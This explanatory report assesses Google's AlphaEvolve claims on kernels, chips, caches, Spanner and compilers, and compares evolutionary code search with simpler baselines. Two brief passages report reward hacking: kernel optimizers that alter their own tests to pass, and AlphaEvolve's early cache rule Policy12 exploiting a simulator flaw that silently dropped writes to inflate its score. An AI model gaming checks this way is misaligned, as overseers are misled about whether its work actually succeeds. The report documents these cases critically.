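Amdahl's law also assumes that the rest of the training has to wait for the kernel. Large models train on many chips that spend part of their time exchanging data, and Tschand and colleagues point out that the overall speed then depends on how well communication and computation overlap. If a chip has to wait for data from another chip anyway, finishing the kernel sooner saves no time. The kernel may therefore have been running for more than 5% of the time.

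Novikov and colleagues call the 1% cut in Gemini's training time a "corresponding" reduction, but do not say whether they timed training with both rules or calculated the saving from the kernel's share. A calculation that ignored overlap could overstate the saving. Still, Google could easily time a few hundred training steps with each rule, and a 1% difference should be detectable if everything else stays the same.

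Taken at face value, a 1% reduction in training time would shorten a 100-day training run to 99 days, or Google could use the extra day to keep training the model. Every later run that uses the kernel benefits in the same way, as long as the rule still suits the model and the chip.

AlphaEvolve can save far more time where one bottleneck dominates. In its May 2026 review, Google DeepMind reported that Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, used it to speed up both the training and the running of its models of forces between atoms about fourfold. By Amdahl's law, the code that AlphaEvolve improved must have taken up at least 75% of the original running time. Gemini's training may have no single kernel that takes up so large a share, and the kernel that AlphaEvolve improved there did not.

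### Attention code for inference

AlphaEvolve also sped up attention during inference (running a finished model), which does not contribute to the 1% reduction in training time. Google uses FlashAttention, a common method that computes attention in tiles to avoid writing large intermediate results to main memory. Google's version consists of a Pallas kernel and surrounding JAX code that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs. The XLA compiler produces an intermediate form of this code at each stage of translation.

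Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit these intermediate forms directly. Developers normally read them only to find bugs, and the compiler has already optimized them heavily. They tested this on one configuration of a widely used model that Google runs on GPUs, the graphics processors that most other AI companies use. AlphaEvolve sped up the kernel by 32% and the surrounding steps by 15%, so the gain for the whole module was somewhere between the two, depending on how much of its time went to the kernel. In the announcement, Novikov and colleagues gave the kernel's gain as "up to" 32.5%, which suggests that this was the best result rather than an average.

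Checking correctness took more care than it did for the tiling rule, because AlphaEvolve was rewriting the computation. The evaluator compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs. This catches most mistakes but can miss errors that occur only with unusual inputs, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Their review used some of the skilled labor that the automation is supposed to save.

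This gain applies more narrowly than the one from the tiling rule. If engineers change the model or move it to another chip, XLA generates new code without AlphaEvolve's edits. Novikov and colleagues suggest building such improvements into the compiler, where they would apply automatically to other programs. They don't say that Google has done this or that it has deployed the faster attention code.

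### Engineering time

Novikov and colleagues give two different figures for the engineering time that AlphaEvolve saved on the tiling rule. In the announcement, they write that it cut the work from "weeks of expert effort" to days of automated experiments. In the white paper, dated two days later, they write that the same work had taken "several months of dedicated engineering effort". A few weeks of work spread over several months could explain the difference, but they don't comment on it.

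Neither figure comes from an experiment in which engineers and AlphaEvolve worked on the same task, and the "days" figure may leave out the time people spent setting up the evaluator and checking the result. The order of magnitude is still plausible, because the Google engineers who built MaxKernel also say that writing or optimizing a TPU kernel takes several weeks.

This saving could matter more than the 1%. Each new TPU generation has different memory sizes and speeds, so the kernels need new tiling rules. If experts needed three months to write a good rule for a new chip and AlphaEvolve needed a week, Google would have a fast kernel almost three months sooner, and the experts could work on something else. The total benefit depends on how many kernels Google tunes this way, and Novikov and colleagues describe only one.

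### Encryption kernels with public code

Later work on encryption shows AlphaEvolve's kernel changes in more detail. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but it increases the computation and memory needed by a factor of 100 to 100,000. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* reports results on two encryption schemes, with the public libraries Jaxite and CROSS as starting points.

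The largest gain was in bootstrapping, a step that refreshes encrypted data so that the calculation can continue. AlphaEvolve reduced its time from 10 to 4 milliseconds, a factor of 2.5, through three changes:

- It handled eight passes of a loop together, so that the chip loaded the shared parameters once and reused them.
- It split a large array into two, so that the chip could load one part while computing on the other.
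- It removed a conversion to 8-bit integers. The values lay between 0 and 255, and the existing 16-bit format could already represent all of them exactly.

The third change saved the most time, cutting what remained after the first two by almost half. It depends on both a fact about the encryption scheme and how the chip works, so an engineer who knows only one could easily miss it.

Amdahl's law explains why the overall gain was so much larger than for Gemini. The routine that AlphaEvolve improved took 9.4 of the original 10 milliseconds, so nearly all of its speedup carried over to the whole step. The engineers had first tried to improve smaller operations, such as a single polynomial multiplication, and found no overall speedup. They made progress once they let AlphaEvolve change a larger part of the code and scored its changes on the complete bootstrapping step.

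By the same law, the engineers' explanation of another result is incomplete. In the second scheme, AlphaEvolve made an operation called rotation 1.31 times as fast. The engineers attribute this mainly to a new way of splitting an array, which reduced one stage from 12% of the running time to 4%. But even removing that stage completely would have made rotation only 1.14 times as fast. The measured total may still be correct, but other stages must then have become faster too. The third operation, multiplication, became 1.18 times as fast.

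AlphaEvolve found these improvements within 24 hours, using 100 TPU v5e chips, so a full day's search would take 2,400 chip-hours. That figure excludes the work of the people who wrote the prompts and decided which parts of the code AlphaEvolve could change. They also had to repair the evaluator, because an early version left out some entries of a table that the code was supposed to reproduce.

The final tests encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate code, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. A programmer then reviewed the best program before merging it into the library. The engineers would like to automate this review, but they say that checking whether two such programs are equivalent is an unsolved research problem.

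Anyone with access to a TPU can time the old and new versions of the bootstrapping code, because both are public in Jaxite. The bootstrapping result is therefore better evidence than the Gemini result of what AlphaEvolve can do with a TPU kernel, although it is not evidence about the training time of a language model.

### MaxKernel

AlphaEvolve's tiling search changed only the tile sizes of an existing kernel. MaxKernel, which Google built separately, writes entire Pallas kernels. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic version in which Gemini 3.1 Pro plans a kernel and writes the code. The system compiles the kernel, tests it, tries different tile sizes and records where the kernel spends its time. Gemini uses the results to plan the next attempt, and a run ends after five rounds. The system writes its tests before the search starts and then locks them, because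 kernel optimizers sometimes alter their tests in order to pass.

Wang and colleagues tested MaxKernel on the 50 tasks in JAXBench. The best code from five runs on each task was 1.58 times as fast as the XLA compiler's by geometric mean, though their conclusion gives the figure as 1.62. A single run typically reached 1.39. Even with five runs, MaxKernel beat XLA on only 34 tasks. The average counts the other 16 as equal to XLA, which is reasonable because an engineer would keep the compiler's version.

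A stronger model seems to help a lot. On five of the tasks, Tschand and colleagues gave two Gemini models the same documentation about TPUs and let each improve its kernels over several rounds. The kernels averaged 1.59 times the speed of XLA's with Gemini 3 Flash and 3.82 times with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sample is small, but the result fits the claim by Novikov and colleagues that AlphaEvolve performs better when the model inside it is better. Tschand and colleagues did not test AlphaEvolve, so JAXBench does not show which of Google's two systems writes faster kernels.

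Eight tasks also had expert-written kernels. Wang and colleagues report two sets of average speeds for these tasks. In their introduction, MaxKernel's kernels average 2.32 times the speed of XLA's code and the experts' kernels average 2.02 times. In their detailed results, the averages are 2.69 and 2.43. The table uses the detailed results, again with the best of five MaxKernel runs. The first six kernels compute different kinds of attention.

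| Kernel | Experts, relative to XLA | MaxKernel, relative to XLA | MaxKernel, relative to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash attention | 2.47 | 2.37 | 0.96 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40 | 2.51 | 1.05 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 4.26 | 3.87 | 0.91 |
| Sparse attention | 2.45 | 5.03 | 2.05 |
| Paged attention | 2.41 | 6.74 | 2.80 |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65 | 1.42 | 0.31 |
| Plain matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
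| Grouped matrix multiplication | 1.69 | 2.39 | 1.41 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.69 | 1.11 |

MaxKernel was about 11% faster than the experts on average, but without the paged attention kernel it would have been about 3% slower. On ragged paged attention, it reached less than a third of the experts' speed.

The expert kernels come from a public library, and the tasks come from public code for open models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Wang and colleagues call them production kernels, but they are not the kernels Google uses to train Gemini. Gemini's kernels may well be better tuned, which would leave MaxKernel less room to improve them.

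Comparisons with a compiler also depend on the details of the test. Wang and colleagues found that the experts' kernel for multi-head latent attention was 4.26 times as fast as XLA's version. Tschand and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with Wang's and used the same type of chip, had found the experts' kernel slightly slower than XLA's. Because these results differ so much, a comparison with the experts' kernel within a single test is more informative than any figure relative to XLA.

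MaxKernel's correctness tests allow some error because 16-bit arithmetic is imprecise. For most tasks, an output passes if it differs from the reference value $r$ by no more than $0.01 + 0.01|r|$. If the reference value is 1, anything from 0.98 to 1.02 passes. Wang and colleagues loosened the limits for 11 of the 50 tasks, and for three of those, 0.8 or 1.2 would pass. Tschand and colleagues had used the stricter limit throughout. The actual errors may be much smaller than the limits. But small errors can build up over a long training run, and Wang and colleagues do not report training a model with the new kernels.

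The largest gains came on newer designs, where the comparison was with ordinary JAX code instead of an expert's kernel. For a component of the open model Qwen3-Next, MaxKernel cut the time of a training step from 84.5 to 18 milliseconds, a 4.7-fold speedup. For a form of attention from DeepSeek-V4, its kernel was up to 7.85 times as fast. Throughput rose by only 9.5% on another attention kernel that people had already optimized by hand. Tools like this may help a lab more when it is trying out new designs than during the final training run, because experts have usually tuned the most important kernels by then.

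## Chip circuits, caches, databases and compilers

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on the design of the TPUs that run Gemini's training kernels. In 2026 Google reported results on processor caches, its Spanner database and compilers.

### Removing bits from a TPU circuit

Chip designers describe a circuit in Verilog, a language that looks much like ordinary program code. A line can, for example, define a group of wires that carries a 16-bit number, or make one group carry the sum of two others. Engineers can spend months rewriting this text by hand to make the circuit smaller or cut its power use before synthesis tools translate it into logic gates.

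Chip designers can save space by using fewer bits to store numbers. Suppose a circuit multiplies pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up four of the products. Each product is at most 255 × 255 = 65,025, which fits in 16 bits. The total is at most 260,100, which fits in 18 bits because they can hold any number up to 262,143. A cautious designer might instead allow one extra bit for each of the three additions and make the result 19 bits wide. The 19th bit would always be zero, so its wires and gates would waste area.

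Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an already heavily optimized arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit. They wanted to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it computes. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming TPU.

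However, Novikov and colleagues add that synthesis tools later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have been just as small without AlphaEvolve. The remaining claim is that Gemini could improve expert-written Verilog earlier than the standard tools, in a form that chip designers could read and accept. Novikov and colleagues suggest that this could shorten chip design but report no time saved. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria wrote in December 2025 that AlphaEvolve had "accelerated the design of our next-generation TPUs" by finding more efficient circuits. The AlphaEvolve white paper describes only one circuit and doesn't support the claim about speed.

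In their May 2026 review, Novikov and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, who says AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon of its next TPUs. This is probably a different circuit from the one in 2025, because Dean's description hardly fits that earlier removal of bits. Google has not said what the new circuit does, how much area or power it saves, or whether synthesis tools would have found it too, and no technical paper about it seems to have appeared. Gemini benefits only once Google has manufactured and installed the new chips, which limits how fast such gains can compound.

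### Deciding what a cache should keep

A processor keeps copies of some data in a cache, a small memory that it can read much faster than main memory. When the cache is full and new data arrives, a replacement rule determines which block of data to discard. The textbook rule discards the least recently used block.

Suppose a cache holds two blocks, and a program reads blocks A, B and C in that order, three times over. Here, the textbook rule always discards the block that the program will read next, so all nine reads go to main memory. If the rule is never to discard A, two of the reads come from the cache. The best possible rule is to discard the block whose next use is furthest away, which raises that to three. This requires knowing future reads, so practical rules rely on predictions.

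*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly describes the work behind Google's claim that AlphaEvolve found better cache replacement rules in two days instead of months. Its wording is nearly identical to Google's, and the May 2026 review thanks Gupta and Jain. The researchers connected AlphaEvolve to ChampSim, a public processor simulator, and scored each rule mainly by how many instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle. The search started from the code of Mockingjay, a 2022 rule that uses the instruction that fetched a block to predict when the program will next need that block.

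The two-day search produced a rule called Policy62. On recordings of 11 Google workloads, with four simulated cores, it completed 8.2% more instructions per cycle than the textbook rule. The best earlier rule, SHiP, gained 2.9%, and the published gain of 5.3% is the difference between the two. Those figures are for a processor that also prefetches, loading data before the program requests it. Without prefetching, the gains were 6.1% and 3.0%. Mockingjay had been the best rule on standard tests, but with prefetching it ran Google's workloads 9.5% more slowly than the textbook rule.

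Policy62 works much like SHiP. Both keep counters for the instructions that fetch data and use them to estimate whether that data will be useful again. SHiP typically updates a counter only when a block leaves the cache. Policy62 updates it at every access, raising it if the data was in the cache and lowering it if it wasn't, so its estimates adjust sooner. Policy62 also labels each counter with a 3-bit tag, so that different instructions are less likely to share one by accident.

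The comparison favors Policy62 because the search tailored it to the same 11 workloads used in the final test. The final test differed only in running longer, for 75 million instructions instead of 20 million, which is still a small fraction of a second on a real processor. AlphaEvolve needed 18 days to beat Mockingjay by 0.9% on SPEC 2006, an older set of benchmark programs that cache researchers have studied for years. That result is probably a better guide to what AlphaEvolve can add to expert work. The margin is close to the 1.2% by which Mockingjay had beaten its predecessor.

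The "months" in Google's claim are an estimate. Gupta and colleagues write that designing such a rule by hand "would require" months of effort. The May 2026 review says the task "previously required" that effort, although nobody seems to have designed such a rule by hand. For SPEC 2006, Gupta and colleagues asked the creators of earlier rules how long they had worked, and concluded that AlphaEvolve made its gains 3–5 times as fast.

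Policy12, an early rule found by AlphaEvolve, appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3–4%, but the gain came from a flaw in the simulator. The rule sent some writes past the cache, which ChampSim doesn't support, so the data was lost and the simulated memory had less work to do. ChampSim contained a check against this, but the compiler removed it when the team built the simulator for speed. The simulator replays recorded instructions and never computes a program's result, so the lost data didn't cause a wrong answer that would have exposed the problem. The search ran without human help, but Gupta and colleagues also had to check by hand that the final rules were practical to build and stayed within the storage limit.

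All these results come from simulation. A processor's replacement rule is part of its hardware, so Google cannot install a new one across its existing machines as it did with Borg's scheduling rule. Google has not said that any chip uses Policy62. But a chip could allow some of its rule's settings to be changed later. When Gupta and colleagues tuned 13 such settings separately for each SPEC program, the simulated processor gained about another 1.5%.

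### Rewriting less data in Spanner

According to the May 2026 review, AlphaEvolve refined the rules for compaction in Spanner, Google's distributed database. Spanner uses a log-structured merge-tree, a common way to organize data on disk. New entries collect in a memory table, which the database writes to disk as a sorted file when it is full. Compaction later merges these files into larger ones and drops outdated values, so that reads have fewer files to search.

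Every merge writes data to disk again. Write amplification measures this extra work:

$$\text{write amplification} = \frac{\text{data written to storage}}{\text{data that users asked to write}}.$$

Suppose four batches of 1 GB arrive, with no outdated values to drop. The table compares a database that merges after every batch with one that merges all four files at the end.

| Batch | Written if merging every time | Written if merging once |
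|---|---|---|
| First | 1 GB | 1 GB |
| Second | 1 + 2 = 3 GB | 1 GB |
| Third | 1 + 3 = 4 GB | 1 GB |
| Fourth | 1 + 4 = 5 GB | 1 + 4 = 5 GB |
| Total | 13 GB | 8 GB |
| Write amplification | 3.25 | 2 |

Waiting cuts write amplification by 38%, but before the final merge a read may search four files instead of one. *Multi-Queue SSD I/O Modeling & Its Implications for Data Structure Design* (2025) describes the same trade-off in RocksDB, a widely used storage engine. Merging less often reduces writes, but it slows reads and leaves outdated values on disk for longer. Larger databases arrange their files in levels of increasing size, and the size ratio between levels also affects this balance, as *Characterize LSM-tree Compaction Performance via On-Device LLM Inference* (2026) explains.

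Some compaction rules save work rather than just postpone it. RocksDB, for instance, picks the file whose key range overlaps the fewest files in the next level. If all files are the same size, merging a file that overlaps two others writes about three files' worth of data, while merging one that overlaps eight writes about nine. Choosing files better could reduce writes with little effect on reads.

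Google reports that AlphaEvolve reduced Spanner's write amplification by 20%. If Spanner previously wrote 10 GB for every 1 GB that users stored, it would now write 8 GB. This would reduce wear on the drives and leave them more time for other work, but it would not make the database 20% faster or its data 20% smaller.

The 20% figure is hard to judge without knowing how read speed and disk space changed, because the table shows that a database can cut writes by much more than that just by delaying its merges. Spanner's engineers would presumably reject a rule that noticeably slowed reads, but Google has not published the read-speed and disk-space measurements, the old write amplification, or the share of Spanner's databases that the 20% covers. No paper or engineering post about the change seems to be public, so the evidence for it is a single sentence in the review.

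### Smaller and faster compiled programs

The review also states that AlphaEvolve provided insights for compiler strategies that reduced the storage footprint of software by "nearly 9%". Storage footprint here means the size of the compiled programs, not the data they store. The figure almost certainly comes from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which reports an average reduction of 8.79% across more than ten of Google's production programs.

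AlphaEvolve rewrote a rule in LLVM, the compiler framework that Google uses for much of its software. The rule decides when to inline a function, which means replacing a call to it with a copy of its code. If a function takes up 30 bytes, each call takes 5, and the program calls it from one place, inlining reduces the total from 35 bytes to 30. With three calls, inlining increases the total from 45 bytes to 90, unless the compiler can simplify the copies. For example, if a call always passes the same constant, the compiler may be able to delete most of the code in that copy.

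Gemini wrote the decision logic, and a separate tuning program, Vizier, chose the numbers in it. When Gemini chose the numbers too, over 65% of the candidates were invalid, compared with 13% when Vizier chose them. The search reached a 5% reduction on one of Google's search programs in about five hours. The final rule very readily inlines functions that have only one caller. The rule cannot make a program incorrect, because LLVM first checks whether each inlining is allowed.

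The 8.79% reduction is relative to LLVM's standard hand-written rule. A neural network that Google trained about two years earlier had already shrunk the same programs by 8.52% on average, so AlphaEvolve's rule makes them only about 0.3% smaller than Google's existing tool did. Google's *MLGO* (2022) had reported a 6.3% reduction for the Fuchsia operating system with an earlier neural rule. In a talk on Magellan, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) listed mobile Chrome and Android apps as further users of such rules. Most of the "nearly 9%" was therefore available for software like this before AlphaEvolve.

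The new rule is easier to maintain, though. It has 143 lines of ordinary C++, while LLVM's hand-written rule has 2,115 but also has to serve other goals. Engineers can ship the new rule without a neural network, as with Borg's scheduling rule.

Making programs faster was harder than making them smaller. Starting from a rule that never inlines anything, AlphaEvolve with Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled at 2.4% below the performance of LLVM's standard rule. From the same start, Gemini 3 Pro could not beat the standard rule in about a week. It succeeded only when Chen and colleagues started it from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule, with a gain of 0.61%. They also tried the method on the XLA compiler. On a public contest problem about dividing a model's computation among chips, AlphaEvolve did about as well as the top entries, but the rule it found was not yet part of XLA.

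In Magellan, Gemini wrote a complete decision rule for inlining, a well-established optimization, and chose which properties of the program the rule should examine. A reader who replied on a compiler mailing list (*Re: Paper: Magellan*, 2026) understated this work by objecting that it only selects tuning parameters.

The objection applies somewhat better to a second compiler project. In *AI-PROPELLER*, Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve and Vizier to arrange a program's code in memory so that pieces that run one after another sit close together, even if they belong to different functions. Much of the new rule consists of new values for three constants, although AlphaEvolve also changed how the final order is stored. The tests ran on real processors, and results varied by only 0.02–0.04% between runs. The search took 2.7 days.

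The resulting rule made Clang, LLVM's own C++ compiler, 1.6% faster than the best existing layout method did. When Ananda and colleagues forced each function's code back together, the gain fell to about 0.3%, which shows that most of it came from mixing code across functions. The same rule made no difference on Google Search, but after they retuned it for Search, it improved performance by 0.23% over Google's production layout method. Though smaller, this gain is more relevant to Google's infrastructure because Google had already optimized Search heavily.

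### How much Google disclosed

In the 2025 white paper, Novikov and colleagues explain, for all four infrastructure results, what AlphaEvolve started from, what it tried to improve and how people or tests verified the result. They give the size of every gain except the circuit's and print the scheduling rule in full. The May 2026 review describes each new result in a sentence or two, without baselines or test procedures.

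Separate papers on the cache and compiler results supply more detail, including failed searches, comparisons with several older methods and, for the cache rule, an account of how AlphaEvolve cheated. Such details can change how a reader interprets a headline figure, as the neural network's 8.52% does for the "nearly 9%". The new TPU circuit and the Spanner change have no such papers, so outsiders cannot tell whether similar details would make those gains look smaller. Yet these are the two 2026 results that Google presents most clearly as improvements to its own chips and services.

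An earlier dispute over chip design shows how long such uncertainty can last. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a system later named AlphaChip could arrange the blocks of a chip in hours, at least as well as human experts. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested a reconstruction of the method in 2023 and found that older methods and a commercial tool usually did better. They could not repeat the original test on Google's TPU designs, which are secret. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the critics had skipped the system's training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped training too soon. *Nature* kept the paper and published an addendum. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google DeepMind presents the work as the start of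 a new line of research.

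## Controlled experiments on what the search contributes

AlphaEvolve's record at Google shows that the system found better programs, but not which part of it was responsible for the improvement. Gemini might have found the same scheduling or tiling rule if an engineer had asked it many times and tested every answer. Researchers have tested this kind of question by changing one part of the system and keeping the rest the same, mostly on mathematical problems and public benchmarks.

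### AlphaEvolve's own ablations

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two of their mathematical tasks: finding better ways to multiply matrices and fitting more spheres around a central one (the kissing-number problem).

| Part removed | What AlphaEvolve did instead | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same initial program every time | both tasks |
| Context in the prompt | Gave the model no background on the problem | both tasks |
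| Self-written prompts | Used only instructions written by people | matrix multiplication |
| Whole-file editing | Changed only the function that measures errors | matrix multiplication |
| Stronger model | Used a single small model | matrix multiplication |

Removing any of the tested parts lowered the score, and Novikov and colleagues describe each part's contribution as significant. They ran each version three times with different random seeds. They report the results only as curves of a combined score, without explaining its scale or stating the computing budget. Readers can rank the versions from these curves but cannot convert the gaps between them into hours or dollars.

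None of these experiments used an infrastructure task, and Google has not published how good Borg's scheduling rule or Gemini's tiling rule would have been without evolution. The results may not carry over to infrastructure, because the multiplication task seems unusually well suited to step-by-step search. One evolved program for that task took 15 mutations, which changed several parts of the code. The scheduling rule is a seven-line formula that a model could conceivably write in a single attempt.

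The small-model test also changed two things at once. The full system mixes a strong model with a weaker one, so the score may have dropped because the strong model was missing or because the proposals became less varied.

### Search cost and model choice

AlphaEvolve can run many parallel threads, each of which prompts the model for new programs and tests them. Georgiev and colleagues measured how the number of threads affects speed and total model calls. They used an inequality from analysis because its evaluator is fast, and averaged the results over 100 runs with 2 threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10, and 10 with 20. With 20 threads, AlphaEvolve beat the best published bound much sooner than with 2, but it needed more model calls in total.

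Doubling the number of threads about doubles the calls made per hour. Since the total number of calls rose, doubling the threads must have cut the search time by less than half. For example, if 2 threads need 10 hours and 20 threads need 2 hours, the larger search finishes in a fifth of the time but uses 40 thread-hours instead of 20. Georgiev and colleagues recommend fewer threads when money matters more than time. Speed probably matters more for a kernel that runs throughout Gemini's training, because Google loses a day's savings for every day the search takes.

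They also compared an expensive model with a much smaller one that cost about 1/15 as much per input token and 1/30 as much per output token (a token is a word or part of a word). On the inequality, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. If both models' prompts and answers were equally long, it cost 7–13% as much as the expensive model in total. Many runs with the cheapest model beat the published bound for a few dollars in calls. On the harder problem of Nikodym sets, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

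This comparison leaves out the cost of testing the programs. Let $m$ be the price of a model call and $e$ the cost of testing one candidate, and suppose the weak model needs $r$ times as many candidates. The weak model is cheaper overall only if

$$r\,(m_{\text{weak}} + e) < m_{\text{strong}} + e, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e < \frac{m_{\text{strong}} - r\,m_{\text{weak}}}{r - 1}.$$

With made-up prices of 1 cent and 20 cents per call and $r = 2$, the limit is 18 cents per test. Checking an inequality for a minute or two on one processor costs far less. A test that occupies several AI chips for minutes can easily cost more, which makes the strong model cheaper overall even though each call costs 20 times as much. Tests in infrastructure searches often exceed the limit. The search for faster encryption kernels, for example, kept 100 TPUs available for a day.

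When tests require little computing, a stronger model may have little advantage over a weaker one that uses the same amount of computing. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) compared models by the amount of computing they used instead of the number of calls, and the differences among capable models largely disappeared.

### Repeated sampling as a competitor

The simplest alternative to evolution is to give a model the same task many times and keep the best program. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this and a slightly more elaborate method, sequential conditioned sampling, in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. In sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, sees a random selection of those that ran without errors, and writes another batch. Neither method uses the programs' scores to decide what the model sees next.

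AlphaEvolve is not public, so Gideoni and colleagues compared these baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open evolutionary system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. They used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Every method got Gemini 2.5 models, the same short prompts and a budget of $20 per problem. The table gives the results for six of the nine problems, along with AlphaEvolve's published results.

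| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
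| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Of the nine problems, plain repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert advice. On the kissing number problem, $20 of sampling fell short of AlphaEvolve's result.

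The comparison with ShinkaEvolve has two weaknesses. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of the narrow results might reverse in a second run. The baselines also used the strongest Gemini 2.5 model for every call, while ShinkaEvolve mixed in cheaper models. Hostility to ShinkaEvolve is unlikely to explain the results, since Risi works at Sakana AI and one of the system's creators helped with the runs.

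Human decisions often mattered more than the choice of search method. ShinkaEvolve reached its best-known circle packing in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in one of three with a minimal prompt. For the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482.

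The baselines also did well outside mathematics. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten tasks that required heuristics for hard optimization problems. But each method wrote only 50 programs per task, which gave evolution few chances to build on its early results.

Google DeepMind does not seem to have published a reply. Gideoni and colleagues point to later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, a group that includes several members of the AlphaEvolve team. That work supports the challenge more than it rebuts it, because the group found that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems, with hundreds of dollars spent per experiment.

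Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research tested the same idea on problems closer to Google's infrastructure. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, they analyzed 600 runs of three open evolutionary systems. They argue that comparing these systems with repeated sampling by number of programs is unfair, because an evolutionary prompt has to contain earlier programs. Each new program therefore uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent attempt uses 4,000 to 6,000. The table compares the systems with repeated sampling when both get the same number of tokens.

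| Task | Evolution's lead in score |
|---|---|
| Scheduling requests to language models | 0% |
| Planning cheap data transfers | −1% to 5% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2% to 4% |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% |
| Heilbronn triangles | 23% to 28% |

Comparing evolution and sampling at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of programs changes the result less than the title of Oved and colleagues' paper suggests. After they excluded invalid programs, evolution's average lead over sampling was 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal tokens. Excluding the invalid programs made a much bigger difference, because one of them had appeared to beat sampling fivefold.

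Oved and colleagues treat evolution's leads over repeated sampling as lower bounds, because their results understate what evolution can do with more computing. They had only 8,000 independent attempts per task, so they stopped the comparison after about a fifth of the evolutionary systems' recorded work. By then repeated sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks, while the evolutionary systems were still getting better.

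A small lead can be valuable in a data center. On the transaction task, a 4% higher score means the whole workload finishes in about 4% less time. Google rolled out a scheduling rule across its entire fleet for a gain of 0.7%. Even if repeated sampling gets most of the improvement cheaply, a company with enough machines may still pay for evolution to get the rest.

Evolution clearly helped in at least one engineering study. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) searched for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each method got ten runs of up to 64 programs, all with the same model. The evolutionary versions kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts. The budget limited programs, not tokens, so evolution may have used more tokens. But given how little prompting alone gained from later attempts, more of them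 would probably not have closed the gap.

Comparisons based on a few runs can also favor the wrong system. A companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), ranked the same three systems by a typical single run and by the best of forty runs. On the data-transfer task, EvoX ranked last by a typical run but first by the best of forty. The best run length also varied. On the transaction task, AdaEvolve did best with 40 steps per run, beyond which the budget was better used on new runs. Three runs per version, as in AlphaEvolve's ablations, are enough to detect large effects but may misrank versions that perform similarly.

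### What the edits change

A rising score does not show whether a search is inventing new methods or adjusting old ones. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the edits. They recorded 121 runs of four open systems, each 100 steps long, on mathematical problems and programming contests, and had a language model sort every edit into one or more of nine types.

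The most common type of edit was tuning, which means changing numbers in the program. Edits that made a program more efficient or changed its structure were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.6 times those of other edits. Adding an outside software library had the highest odds, at 3.6 times, but there were only 104 such edits and the automatic labels were least reliable for that type.

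In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five steps before. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

Pelleriti and colleagues next tested how much of the gain in score depended on luck. They picked 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and sent the prompt that produced each one to a model ten more times. The new programs almost never matched the original, but they typically reached 76% of its score. Much of the gain therefore came from the earlier programs and instructions in the prompt, and the rest came from luck.

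They then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only the numbers in them with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next. With 24 tests per program, this tuning matched or beat the evolutionary run's final score for 13 of 15 programs. In one case, the full run reached 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of that run reached 0.886.

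So the later part of an evolutionary run can be an inefficient way to choose numbers. Evolution still had to produce the programs that Bayesian optimization tuned, and this test did not cover infrastructure code. Google's compiler projects had already split the work this way, using Gemini to write the code and Vizier to tune the numbers in it.

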